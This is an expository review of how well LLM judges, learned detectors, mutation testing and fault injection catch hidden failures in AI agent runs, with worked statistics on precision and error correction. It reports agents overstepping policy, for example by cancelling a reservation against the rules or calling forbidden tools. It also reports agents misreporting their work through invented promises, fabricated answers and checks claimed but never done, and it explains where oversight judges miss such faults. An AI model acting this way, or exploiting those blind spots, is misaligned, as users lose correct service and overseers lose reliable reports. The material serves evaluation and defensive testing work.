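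The benchmark can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by hand without seeing any automatic verdict. Weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, their labels imply that the agents mishandled about 43% of tasks. The judge caught only about 8% of those and wrongly failed about 3% of the rest. In one failure the judge missed, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, and the conversation ended politely.

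Im also tried a simple program that checks only whether a task calls for a change to the database and whether one happened. It caught all 11 forbidden changes in the labelled sample, while GPT-4.1 mini accepted 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up. But the program's perfect score was guaranteed, because Im defined a forbidden change as any change to the database in a task that called for none, which is what the program detects.

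A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs where the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The program caught 24 of them, the benchmark's score caught 40, and GPT-4.1 mini caught 6 to 9.

None of the four automatic methods judged policy compliance better than a rule that called every run compliant, which would have agreed with the human labels 68.8% of the time. The annotators' own kappa was only 0.31, even after they met to agree on their criteria. When two people who have read the same policy disagree this much, a judge's low agreement with them may be due as much to the difficulty of the question as to the judge's mistakes.

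### Faults outside the judge's view

Some misses happen because the judge never sees the evidence. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and a script that handles every request correctly, then made 300 faulty runs by changing one step of a correct run in each. In 200 of them, the final reply stayed exactly the same. One such fault was issuing a refund without the required eligibility check.

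A judge running on Qwen2.5-14B read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of these 200 runs, depending on the type of fault, which looks like partial success. But it had received exactly the same text for the clean originals, and it flagged those just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their clean originals flagged},$$

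which was zero here. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 runs and none of the 100 clean runs in the test set.

The judge's instructions mattered as well as the evidence it saw. When the judge could see every step but was asked only about the reply, $\Delta$ fell from 1 to 0.69. The judge that checked each step often missed problems in the reply. Some runs ended with an invented promise, phrased in one of four wordings. The judge caught one wording all 8 times, but the other three only once in 42 runs. One reply claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the trace, and the judge checked all six steps and passed it. Taking a majority of three verdicts didn't help, because all three were wrong in 32 of the 42 runs that the majority missed.

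A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but it also flagged every clean run.

Planted faults can make a judge look better than it is. When Qwen2.5-14B handled 60 requests itself, automatic checks found 13 faulty runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked each step caught 6 of those 13, whereas it had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi planted.

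Shortening the trace to save money can also hide evidence. In part of Im's experiment, a model had to approve each database change before the agent made it, but the model received only the first 800 characters of each message. It rejected one valid order change five times because the order's status was at character 950 of a tool result.

### Narrow questions and missing categories

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated test conversations to study a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring faults, and the automatic quality check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the check had flagged none of the conversations.

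Most of the faults the judge missed spanned several turns. By the researchers' rough ratings, it was moderately good at catching a reply in the wrong language or an invented statistic, both of which are visible in one message. It rarely caught unordered items in the cart or mishandled order confirmations. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether that was safe depended on what the customer had added to the cart earlier.

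The rubric explains part of this, because it covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. Half of the 30 recurring faults that the reviewers eventually found had no category, such as those involving the state of the cart, safeguards and allergies. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug, and did so in 125 of 220 conversations. It wrote 114 notes about order confirmation or the cart, and 113 of the conversations with those notes lost marks for brand voice. Neither the notes nor the marks could block a release, because the release check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. The 0 out of 23 is therefore a result for the whole system, and the judge itself may have noticed more.

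Zhang, Wang and Lei go further and conclude that the model often detects the defect, but they don't report checking whether the 125 notes were right. The judge wrote one for 57% of conversations. Two annotators read a sample of 80 conversations, and one found defects in only 15, the other in only 9. If that sample is typical, many of the notes were probably false alarms.

Model judgments agree best with human judgments on much narrower questions. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 842 tasks based on written professional procedures. Two experts split the requirements for the finished work and the process into single items with explicit conditions for passing. GPT-5.5 judged each item using the trace and the final files. On 941 items from 50 tasks, two runs of the judge differed from human judgments on 3.6% and 3.4%, with a kappa of about 0.90. The two runs differed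 from each other on 3.3%, almost as often as they differed from human judgments.

This judge had a stronger model, more evidence and narrower questions than Im's, so comparing the two studies can't show which of these mattered most. Mohammadi's experiment is better evidence that the view and the instructions matter, because the model stayed the same.

Even so, the absolute scores depended on the judge. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the ranking of three agents didn't change, but the share of tasks on which Opus 4.8 met every process requirement fell from 26% to 8%. Small disagreements on single items also add up when an agent has to pass them all. If a judge and a person disagree independently on 3.5% of items, they will disagree on at least one item in a list of eight in about 25% of tasks.

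Splitting a question into narrow items can also lose part of its meaning. For the reviewing agent's objection, the rubric items might be whether the reply mentions the refund terms and whether it gives a reason for accepting them. A judge and a person would probably agree on both, but an agent could satisfy them with a stock sentence without reconsidering the booking. Whether an agent kept its role seems easier to judge, since human reviewers agreed with 91% of the echoing judge's verdicts.

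### Detectors that learn from past runs

A detector can also learn to recognise faulty runs without a rubric, from measurements such as their length. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recorded 4,275 runs of a stock-market assistant and 894 of a research-writing assistant. (The normal and faulty runs they list for the first add up to 4,725, so one of the figures must be a misprint.) They described each run by 16 features, including its steps, running time and use of text. An XGBoost classifier, trained on both normal and faulty runs, correctly labelled 98% of test runs for the stock-market assistant and 95% for the research-writing assistant. SVDD, which learned a boundary around the normal runs alone, reached 96% and 90%.

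The labels made this task easier than it sounds. A run counted as faulty if it produced an error, used any agent or tool more than once, or left the path an expert expected. The total number of steps and the number of distinct steps were among the most useful features. If the total is larger, a step was repeated, so the detector was partly relearning a rule that a program could apply directly. The labels also don't cover answers that leave out requested information, although Pathak and colleagues list these as silent failures.

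XGBoost missed 13 of 438 faulty runs in the stock-market test. These tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without an error or a repetition, so they are the closest to hidden failures.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared each step of a run with steps from successful runs. They used activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, recorded just before each step. If $h_t$ is the list of $d$ activations at step $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations in successful runs, the step's score is

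$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2.$$

The method scores each run by its most unusual step. On 660 τ-bench runs, it had an AUROC of 0.79, where guessing scores 0.5. Counting steps scored 0.72 because failing runs tended to be longer, so most of the improvement over guessing was available without looking at the content. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge classified 99% of runs as failures and scored 0.43. The method also requires activations, which most users of commercial models cannot access.

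Most of the failures were omissions, where the agent stopped before finishing. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found only 66 in which a step had made the goal unreachable. In the others, each step can look like a step from a successful run, and the run fails because a later step is missing. A method that looks for the strangest step therefore has little to detect, and its AUROC fell to 0.62 on failures without any tool error.

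The hotel booking has the same problem. Receiving a quote, booking a room and reporting to the customer are all normal steps, and the missing approval doesn't make any of them look unusual. A rule catches the omission because somebody has specified that approval is required.

Naagarajan and Streif chose their successful runs by the final state of the database, so those runs could include hidden failures. If a buyer's agent reveals its limit in most of its successful negotiations, a detector trained on them will treat the leak as normal.

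### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate judge produces many false flags when faults are rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, a judge that catches 90% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones would flag 45 faulty runs and 95 sound ones.

| | Faulty runs | Sound runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Passed | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct, a precision of 32%. The judge is still useful for choosing which runs to read, because 140 runs picked at random would include only seven faulty ones on average. But it shouldn't block runs automatically unless stopping two sound runs for every faulty one is acceptable.

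Naagarajan and Streif's detector would also raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. They recommend using it to rank runs for human review.

To reach 90% precision in the example, the judge could raise only five false alarms in 950 sound runs, a rate of about 0.5%. Showing that the rate is that low takes roughly 600 sound runs with no false alarms. Mohammadi's best judge raised none in 100, so its true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

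### Correcting the estimated failure rate

The judge in the example flags 14% of runs although only 5% are faulty. If its error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered. Let $\theta$ be the true share of faulty runs, $r$ the recall, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the share flagged. The flags come partly from faulty runs and partly from sound ones:

$$p = r\theta + f(1 - \theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.05.$$

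Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form used here, which requires $r > f$. The correction estimates how many runs are faulty but does not identify which ones.

$r$ and $f$ are estimates from a labelled sample, and small errors in them can change the corrected failure rate substantially. If the 10% false-alarm rate came from 10 flags in 100 sound runs, its 95% confidence interval would be about 5% to 18%. At the lower end, the corrected failure rate would be about 11%, and at the upper end it would be negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore adds a confidence interval to the corrected rate and proposes a way of choosing the labelled sample that narrows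 the interval.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge barely separates faulty runs from sound ones. Im's GPT-4.1 mini judge, for example, has a recall of about 8% and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, which is less than 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would move the estimate by more than 20 points. If a check flags nothing, as happened with the coffee agent, the corrected estimate is zero or less, however many defects there are.

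The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled sample as on the runs being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 pairs of peer-review comments and used them to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs, listing constant error rates as an assumption. This assumption could easily fail for agents. A judge validated on an agent that writes "my limit is $200" may miss many more leaks by a newer agent that only hints at the limit.

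### Will stronger judges close the gap?

Many of the poor results come from small or old models, so better judges might solve the problem. Im tested this by giving the 120 labelled runs to stronger models, with and without the policy document.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
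| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |

Without the policy, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught about 70% of mishandled tasks, compared with 8% for GPT-4.1 mini, but it also had a higher false-alarm rate, about 23%. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but marked as failures 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct.

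Some of those 40 verdicts may not be mistakes. The annotators had agreed to call a run compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had corrected missteps along the way. A strict judge could fail the same run for a step that broke the policy. This is plausible, because Sharma and colleagues found at least one broken rule in 83% of Claude's passing runs, but someone would have to read the 40 runs to find out.

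Even strong models struggle to find the first mistake in a long run. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on runs whose steps people had labelled. The best model found the exact step in 27% of coding runs and 32% of terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps about half the time, which may be close enough for someone debugging.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to tell whether a run contains a mistake. They cite F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of up to 88% on terminal tasks. But 75% of those runs contained a mistake, so flagging every run would score 86%. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 80% of the mistake-free terminal runs and 55% of the mistake-free coding runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 17% of the mistake-free coding runs, but it caught just 32% of the faulty ones.

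Training on labelled examples may help more than model size. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. When Scout chose among an agent's attempts at each of 89 terminal tasks, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose, a difference of about five tasks. However, choosing the attempt most likely to pass is a different job from finding faults in runs that have already passed.

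None of these studies tests the newest models, and judges will probably improve. But even a better model can't detect a missing approval without the approval log. It also can't decide for a principal what counts as a fault. If the customer and the developer disagree about whether "I would struggle to go much above $190" is a leak or ordinary bargaining, the judge's measured error rate will depend on whose labels the developer uses to test it.

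## How can the checks themselves be tested?

When a test suite reports no failures, either the agents are sound or the suite can't detect their faults. The quality check on the coffee-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, even though reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Reading runs by hand can reveal what a check misses, but it is slow and finds only the faults that happened to occur. Testers can instead introduce faults deliberately and count how many the suite detects. Researchers have done this by planting secrets among agents and by planting faulty steps for LLM judges to find.

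### Mutation testing

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward introduced mutation testing in 1978. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". These copies are called mutants, and a suite kills a mutant if at least one of its tests can tell the mutant from the original. The mutation score is

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants that some test could kill}}.$$

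The denominator leaves out changes that make no difference to what the program does.

Suppose a developer fixes the buyer's agent in the hotel example, then makes a mutant by deleting the instruction to get the customer's approval. If the simulated customer volunteers approval at the start, the mutant behaves like the original. If the customer waits to be asked, the mutant may book without approval, but a suite that checks only whether a booking exists will still pass it. To detect this mutant, the suite needs a situation that triggers the fault and a check that reads the approval log.

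*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after a change, makes mutants by altering exactly one of an agent's prompt, tools, model or context. Replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym should not change a sound agent's behavior, but removing an instruction should. A suite that fails both mutants is therefore probably too strict.

Faulty tools can be harder to detect than faulty prompts. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic tester detected 28 of 32 mutants with prompt bugs on average, but only 17 of 29 with tool bugs. One reason is that the agent often worked out the correct value from the conversation and ignored the wrong value from the tool. The bug did no harm in those tests, but it could in a conversation that doesn't contain the correct value.

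### Mutating the connections between agents

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) mutates how a team of agents is organised. It describes a workflow as a graph of agents and tools. The graph's connections record which tools each agent may call, which it must not call, and which other agents it can hand a conversation to.

One of their examples is an airline's customer-service workflow with three agents. A triage agent receives each request and hands it to either an FAQ agent, which can look up answers, or a seat-booking agent, which can change a seat. Both specialists can hand the conversation back. The workflow therefore has four handoffs and two permitted agent-tool pairs. The other four pairs are forbidden. For example, the FAQ agent must not change seats.

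An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026), counts such a graph as covered when tests reach every agent, use every permitted tool, follow every handoff and try every forbidden call. That makes $3 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13$ requirements here. A test covers the ban on the FAQ agent changing seats only if it provokes an attempt and the trace records what happened.

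Full coverage still doesn't guarantee that the suite would detect a fault in any of these connections. To measure that, Kahani and Bagherzadeh apply fourteen kinds of change:

| Part of the workflow | Changes |
|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove one, send it to a different agent, reverse it, or add a new one |
| Permitted tools | Remove a permission, point it at another tool, make the tool fail, or rename the tool |
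| Prohibitions | Turn one into a permission, turn a permission into a prohibition, or delete a prohibition |
| Agents | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or clear an agent's instructions |

The airline workflow yields 35 mutants. Kahani and Bagherzadeh use three criteria for killing one:

- Structural: the run has different tool calls, blocked calls or handoffs from the original.
- Outcome: the agent refuses a task that it completed before, or the reverse, or the steps occur in a different order.
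- Safety: an agent successfully calls a tool that the original workflow forbids it to use.

Removing the handoff from triage to the FAQ agent changes the structure. If the lookup tool returns an error, the FAQ agent may make the same calls but be unable to answer, which changes the outcome. If the FAQ agent gains permission to change seats and does so, the safety criterion applies even if the customer gets a good answer.

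Because the agents behave partly at random, each test runs three times on the original and three times on the mutant. A test kills the mutant if at least two of the mutant's runs differ from the original's majority behaviour. This reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. If an unchanged workflow differed from its own majority behaviour in 20% of runs, a test would "kill" an identical copy with probability

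$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 \approx 10\%.$$

With five independent tests, the chance of at least one such false kill would be about 42%. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge that chance can cause individual kills, but argue that it doesn't affect the ranking of the suites. A tester can measure how often false kills occur by including unchanged copies among the mutants.

### Why ordinary tests miss removed restrictions

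The experiment covered ten workflows, with 1,084 mutants and 29,601 agent runs. The full suite had a test for every coverage requirement, and three smaller suites each tested some of those requirements. The first imitated a developer's quick checks by covering agents within two handoffs of the entry point and the tools they were permitted to use. The second imitated a task-success benchmark. For each agent, it had one test that reached the agent and another that used one of its tools. The third tested a random tenth of the requirements.

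| Suite | Structural (983 mutants) | Outcome (1,010 mutants) | Safety (177 mutants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task-success-style | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random tenth | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The task-success-style suite missed 88 of the 177 mutants that allowed a forbidden call, and even the developer-style suite missed 78.

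Deleted prohibitions were the hardest to detect. The three smaller suites killed only 19% to 28% of those mutants under the outcome criterion. An ordinary request gives an agent no reason to try a forbidden action. If a customer asks about baggage, the FAQ agent looks up the answer whether or not it is allowed to change seats. The missing prohibition can make a difference only in a test where that agent is asked to change a seat.

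In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's set-up, deleting a prohibition leaves the tool unavailable until somebody also adds a permission. This doesn't fit their explanation that the deletion gives the agent a new capability, which it seldom uses. None of the 177 safety mutants comes from a deleted prohibition; 116 change a prohibition into a permission, and 61 point a permission at a forbidden tool. The low scores for deleted prohibitions therefore show how rarely ordinary tests attempt a forbidden call. The safety column measures how often those tests miss a dangerous change.

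The same applies to secrets in a negotiation. If a developer accidentally deletes the instruction to keep the price limit private, the buyer's agent may still not reveal it to a hotel that never asks. The suite needs a hotel agent that asks for the limit, and perhaps one that tries to work it out through a series of small questions.

The full suite gets perfect scores by construction, because a mutant counts only if one of that suite's tests can kill it. Size also explains part of the gap, since the full suite has 403 tests and the task-success-style suite can have at most 98. The task-success-style suite is also not a real benchmark, which might have longer and more varied tasks.

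In one respect, though, the comparison makes task-success testing look better than it is, because all four suites use the same three criteria, which are applied to the agents' steps. A benchmark that checks only the final answer couldn't detect a forbidden call that leaves the answer unchanged, even if its tasks led an agent to make one. In addition, all runs used GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model. A more careful model might make fewer forbidden calls on its own initiative, in which case ordinary tests would miss even more of the safety mutants.

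### Injecting faults into messages

Fault injection disturbs a run in progress, for example by dropping a message between two agents, whereas a mutant is faulty before the run starts. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such injected faults into 29 categories at three levels: network problems, what the receiving agent sees, and the effect on the team's work.

Faults at these levels don't match one to one. A fixed network delay sometimes produced a late message and sometimes a timeout. Corrupted network packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text in the tests. To find out how agents react to a wrong message, a tester should therefore alter the message itself.

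The main experiment used 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, with three models and three team arrangements. In the sequential arrangement, a worker sends its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to a final decision-maker. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor delegates the work and checks the evidence. The flat arrangement adds a direct route from the worker to the decision-maker. Zhou and colleagues dropped requests to the worker and made its evidence go missing, arrive too late, or arrive altered, outdated or incomplete.

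Of the 16,200 scheduled faults, 318 never took effect because the run ended before the targeted message. Those runs were excluded to avoid counting runs that never met a fault with runs that coped with one. Of the remaining 15,882 runs, 80.2% failed. Teams with the flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with about 3% for the other two arrangements. Part of this advantage comes from the design, because the direct route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault.

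The most damaging fault depended on the task. With the flat arrangement, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs and 3.1% of software repairs to fail. Incomplete evidence caused 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software repairs to fail.

Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% for incomplete evidence and 26.3% for altered evidence, but zero when the evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. Similarly, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents often made up an answer when tools returned partial or misleading data, but mostly reported the failure when they were denied access. A test suite that injects only crashes and timeouts therefore omits the faults that agents are most likely to overlook.

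Zhou and colleagues call those cases silent failures, but the task score did catch them, sometimes only because it was strict. In one forum task, the final answer matched the expected one, so a benchmark that compared only answers would have passed the run. It failed because the score also required supporting evidence, and three fields of that evidence were missing.

There were also hidden failures in the stricter sense, with 1,457 runs in which the fault changed the agents' state or behaviour and the team still succeeded. The published rates imply about 3,140 successes, so nearly half of the successful runs were affected. Some of these teams may have recovered. But in a smaller experiment, the flat arrangement always succeeded even though an agent had accepted wrong evidence in 97.2% of runs. A check on the evidence removed these errors without changing the success rate, so a task-success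 score would have shown no benefit from it.

Developers can inject faults into their own systems with llmmas-otel, a tool that Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. It can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents, and make tool or model calls time out or return malformed output. It marks each injected fault in the trace, so a tester can confirm that the fault occurred and compare the run with a normal one.

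Their own experiments only added delays. Delaying one message by a second lengthened runs of ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents, by 59.2 seconds on average, compared with 48.1 seconds for delaying a model call. But the medians were in the opposite order, at 6.6 and 13.9 seconds, which shows that a few very long runs dominate the averages. Much of the extra time may come from conversations that happened to run longer, since a delay doesn't change any text. Comparing normal runs with each other would show how much their length varies without added delays.

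### Did the injected fault test what it was meant to?

A fault can take effect without testing the behaviour the tester had in mind. Suppose an airline's tool falsely reports that it has changed a flight. One agent looks up the reservation, sees the old flight, and still tells the customer that the change went through. Another tells the customer the same thing without looking. Both statements are false, but only the first agent ignored evidence that the flight hadn't been changed.

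*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by recording when the agent first sees evidence against the planted falsehood and when it first uses the affected fact. It includes a fault only if an agent could find such evidence with its normal tools before using the fact. In tests of five models on τ-bench tasks with four kinds of fault, the fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

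For the false report of a successful change, their main analysis covered 141 runs. The published rates give this breakdown:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs relying on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the fact | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false report in 72% of all runs, but in only 30% of the runs where they had seen the evidence in time. The 72% therefore measures how far the falsehood spread, not how often agents ignored evidence. The models also differed greatly. DeepSeek V4 Pro never looked at the reservation in its 30 runs and relied on the false report every time. GPT-5.6 Luna looked in time in all 29 runs and relied on the report once.

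Failing to look can itself be a fault, particularly if the procedure requires confirmation, but it is a different fault and may need a different fix. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation back, and reliance on the false report rose from 76 to all 115 runs.

In the hotel example, a tester could make the booking tool return "refundable: true" for a non-refundable room. If the buyer's agent then reports a refundable booking, it would be a mistake to count the report as dishonest unless the agent had also read the correct terms, since otherwise it only repeated what the tool returned.

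An automatic check can make a similar mistake by reacting to the planted fault rather than to the agent's reliance on it. One LLM judge, given the trace and a description of the fault, reported reliance in 16 of 20 faulty runs where the agent had not relied on the fault, but in only 5 of 32 clean runs. Testers therefore need both clean runs and faulty runs where the agent did not rely on the fault. Otherwise, they may credit a judge with detecting reliance when it is only detecting the fault.

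### Planting defects in the scoring program

The program that scores an agent can also have bugs. The audit of τ-bench by Chen found a scoring function that replaced the agent's final database with the reference solution and never restored it. Chen developed eight checks for such programs. Five concern side effects:

- Scoring a run must not change the database.
- Scoring it twice must give the same verdict.
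- The order in which runs are scored must not matter.
- An error during scoring must not leave changes behind.
- The agent's final state must still be there after the session ends.

The other three use known answers. A run that accomplishes nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling of a required output must also pass.

To test these checks, Chen planted seven kinds of defect in the scoring function. Some versions failed to restore the database, restored it only if no error occurred, or left extra actions in the record. Others gave verdicts that depended on the order of scoring, passed every run, ignored the database, or rejected harmless differences in the format of an answer. Chen tested 21 defective versions in τ-bench's retail and airline domains and in an artificial one, for 63 combinations. The defect demonstrably changed the scoring in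 57 of these, and the checks detected 54 of those 57. They reported no defects in the repaired function.

All three misses involved the same version, which suppressed its own errors. The check on error handling found no error to examine, so it recorded "not applicable". A tester should therefore look into "not applicable" results instead of counting them as passes. Chen wrote both the defects and the checks, so the detection rate of 54 out of 57 does not estimate how many unknown bugs the checks would find.

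Such tests would have found the real bug. In a copy of the function with the original bug, the check on the final state failed in every task Chen sampled. With Chen's original set-up, an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check. Correcting the scores lowered the four agents' success rates by 24 to 34 percentage points. The agent that then ranked first led the runner-up by only 1.2 points, too little to establish a winner.

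Scoring a finished run twice needs no language model or human reviewer, so any benchmark could include that check. The known-answer checks are harder to transfer. Chen could not apply the method to AppWorld, because an outside program could not reconstruct the correct final state from the benchmark's records.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Evidence from conventional software is mixed on whether artificial faults are a good way to test the tests. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who used mutation testing wrote more and better tests. They also examined past fixes of serious bugs and found that mutants were coupled with real faults, so developers could have spotted the missing test from a surviving mutant. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults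 and Mutants* (2018) summarises earlier experiments in which carefully selected mutants were a good indicator of a test suite's ability to find real faults, while faults planted by hand made suites look worse than they were.

By contrast, *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a large study by Mike Papadakis and colleagues, who found that mutation scores correlate only weakly with the detection of real faults once test suite size is held constant. Larger suites detect more mutants and more real faults, which can make the scores look more informative than they are. These findings are compatible, because a surviving mutant can point to a particular missing test even if the overall score is a poor guide to which of two equally large suites is better. For agents, that makes the list of surviving mutants more useful than a score such as 0.560.

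Planted faults in agent traces can also be unnaturally easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied benchmarks in which a judge must find the step where a run went wrong. On one benchmark, a simple classifier given only the words of one turn at a time found 65.7% of planted faults but 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which was given the conversation so far, found 48.1% of planted faults and 54.5% of natural ones. The two methods tied at 50.3% over the whole benchmark, but that tie depended on its mix of planted and natural faults.

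Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because every coding failure in that test was planted. Xu and Gao therefore compared planted and natural faults within one group of tasks that excluded coding and mathematics. In that group, the words of a turn helped locate planted faults but not natural ones.

In another benchmark, planting a fault left the agent's written reasoning blank in all later steps. Choosing the last step with any reasoning correctly identified the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these examples scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled the blanks with plausible text. A developer who trains a detector on planted faults should also test it on natural ones.

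Planted faults can also differ in kind from real ones. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark where agents look for the causes of errors in data systems, compared planted faults with ten real incidents and found no fault type in common. Almost all the real incidents were logic mistakes that produced no visible error. Three models ranked in the same order on both sets, which is mildly reassuring, but this would happen by chance one time in six.

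*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced where failed runs went wrong. The largest group of faults, 42%, were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check that never happened, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. These runs had all failed, so the proportions may differ for hidden failures. Dropped messages and broken tools are the easiest faults to inject, but they don't directly reproduce wrong decisions. To cover those, the tester of the hotel booking could let the buyer's agent read the correct refund terms and then replace its next action with a booking of the wrong room. The rest of the suite should detect that booking even though every message arrived and every tool worked.
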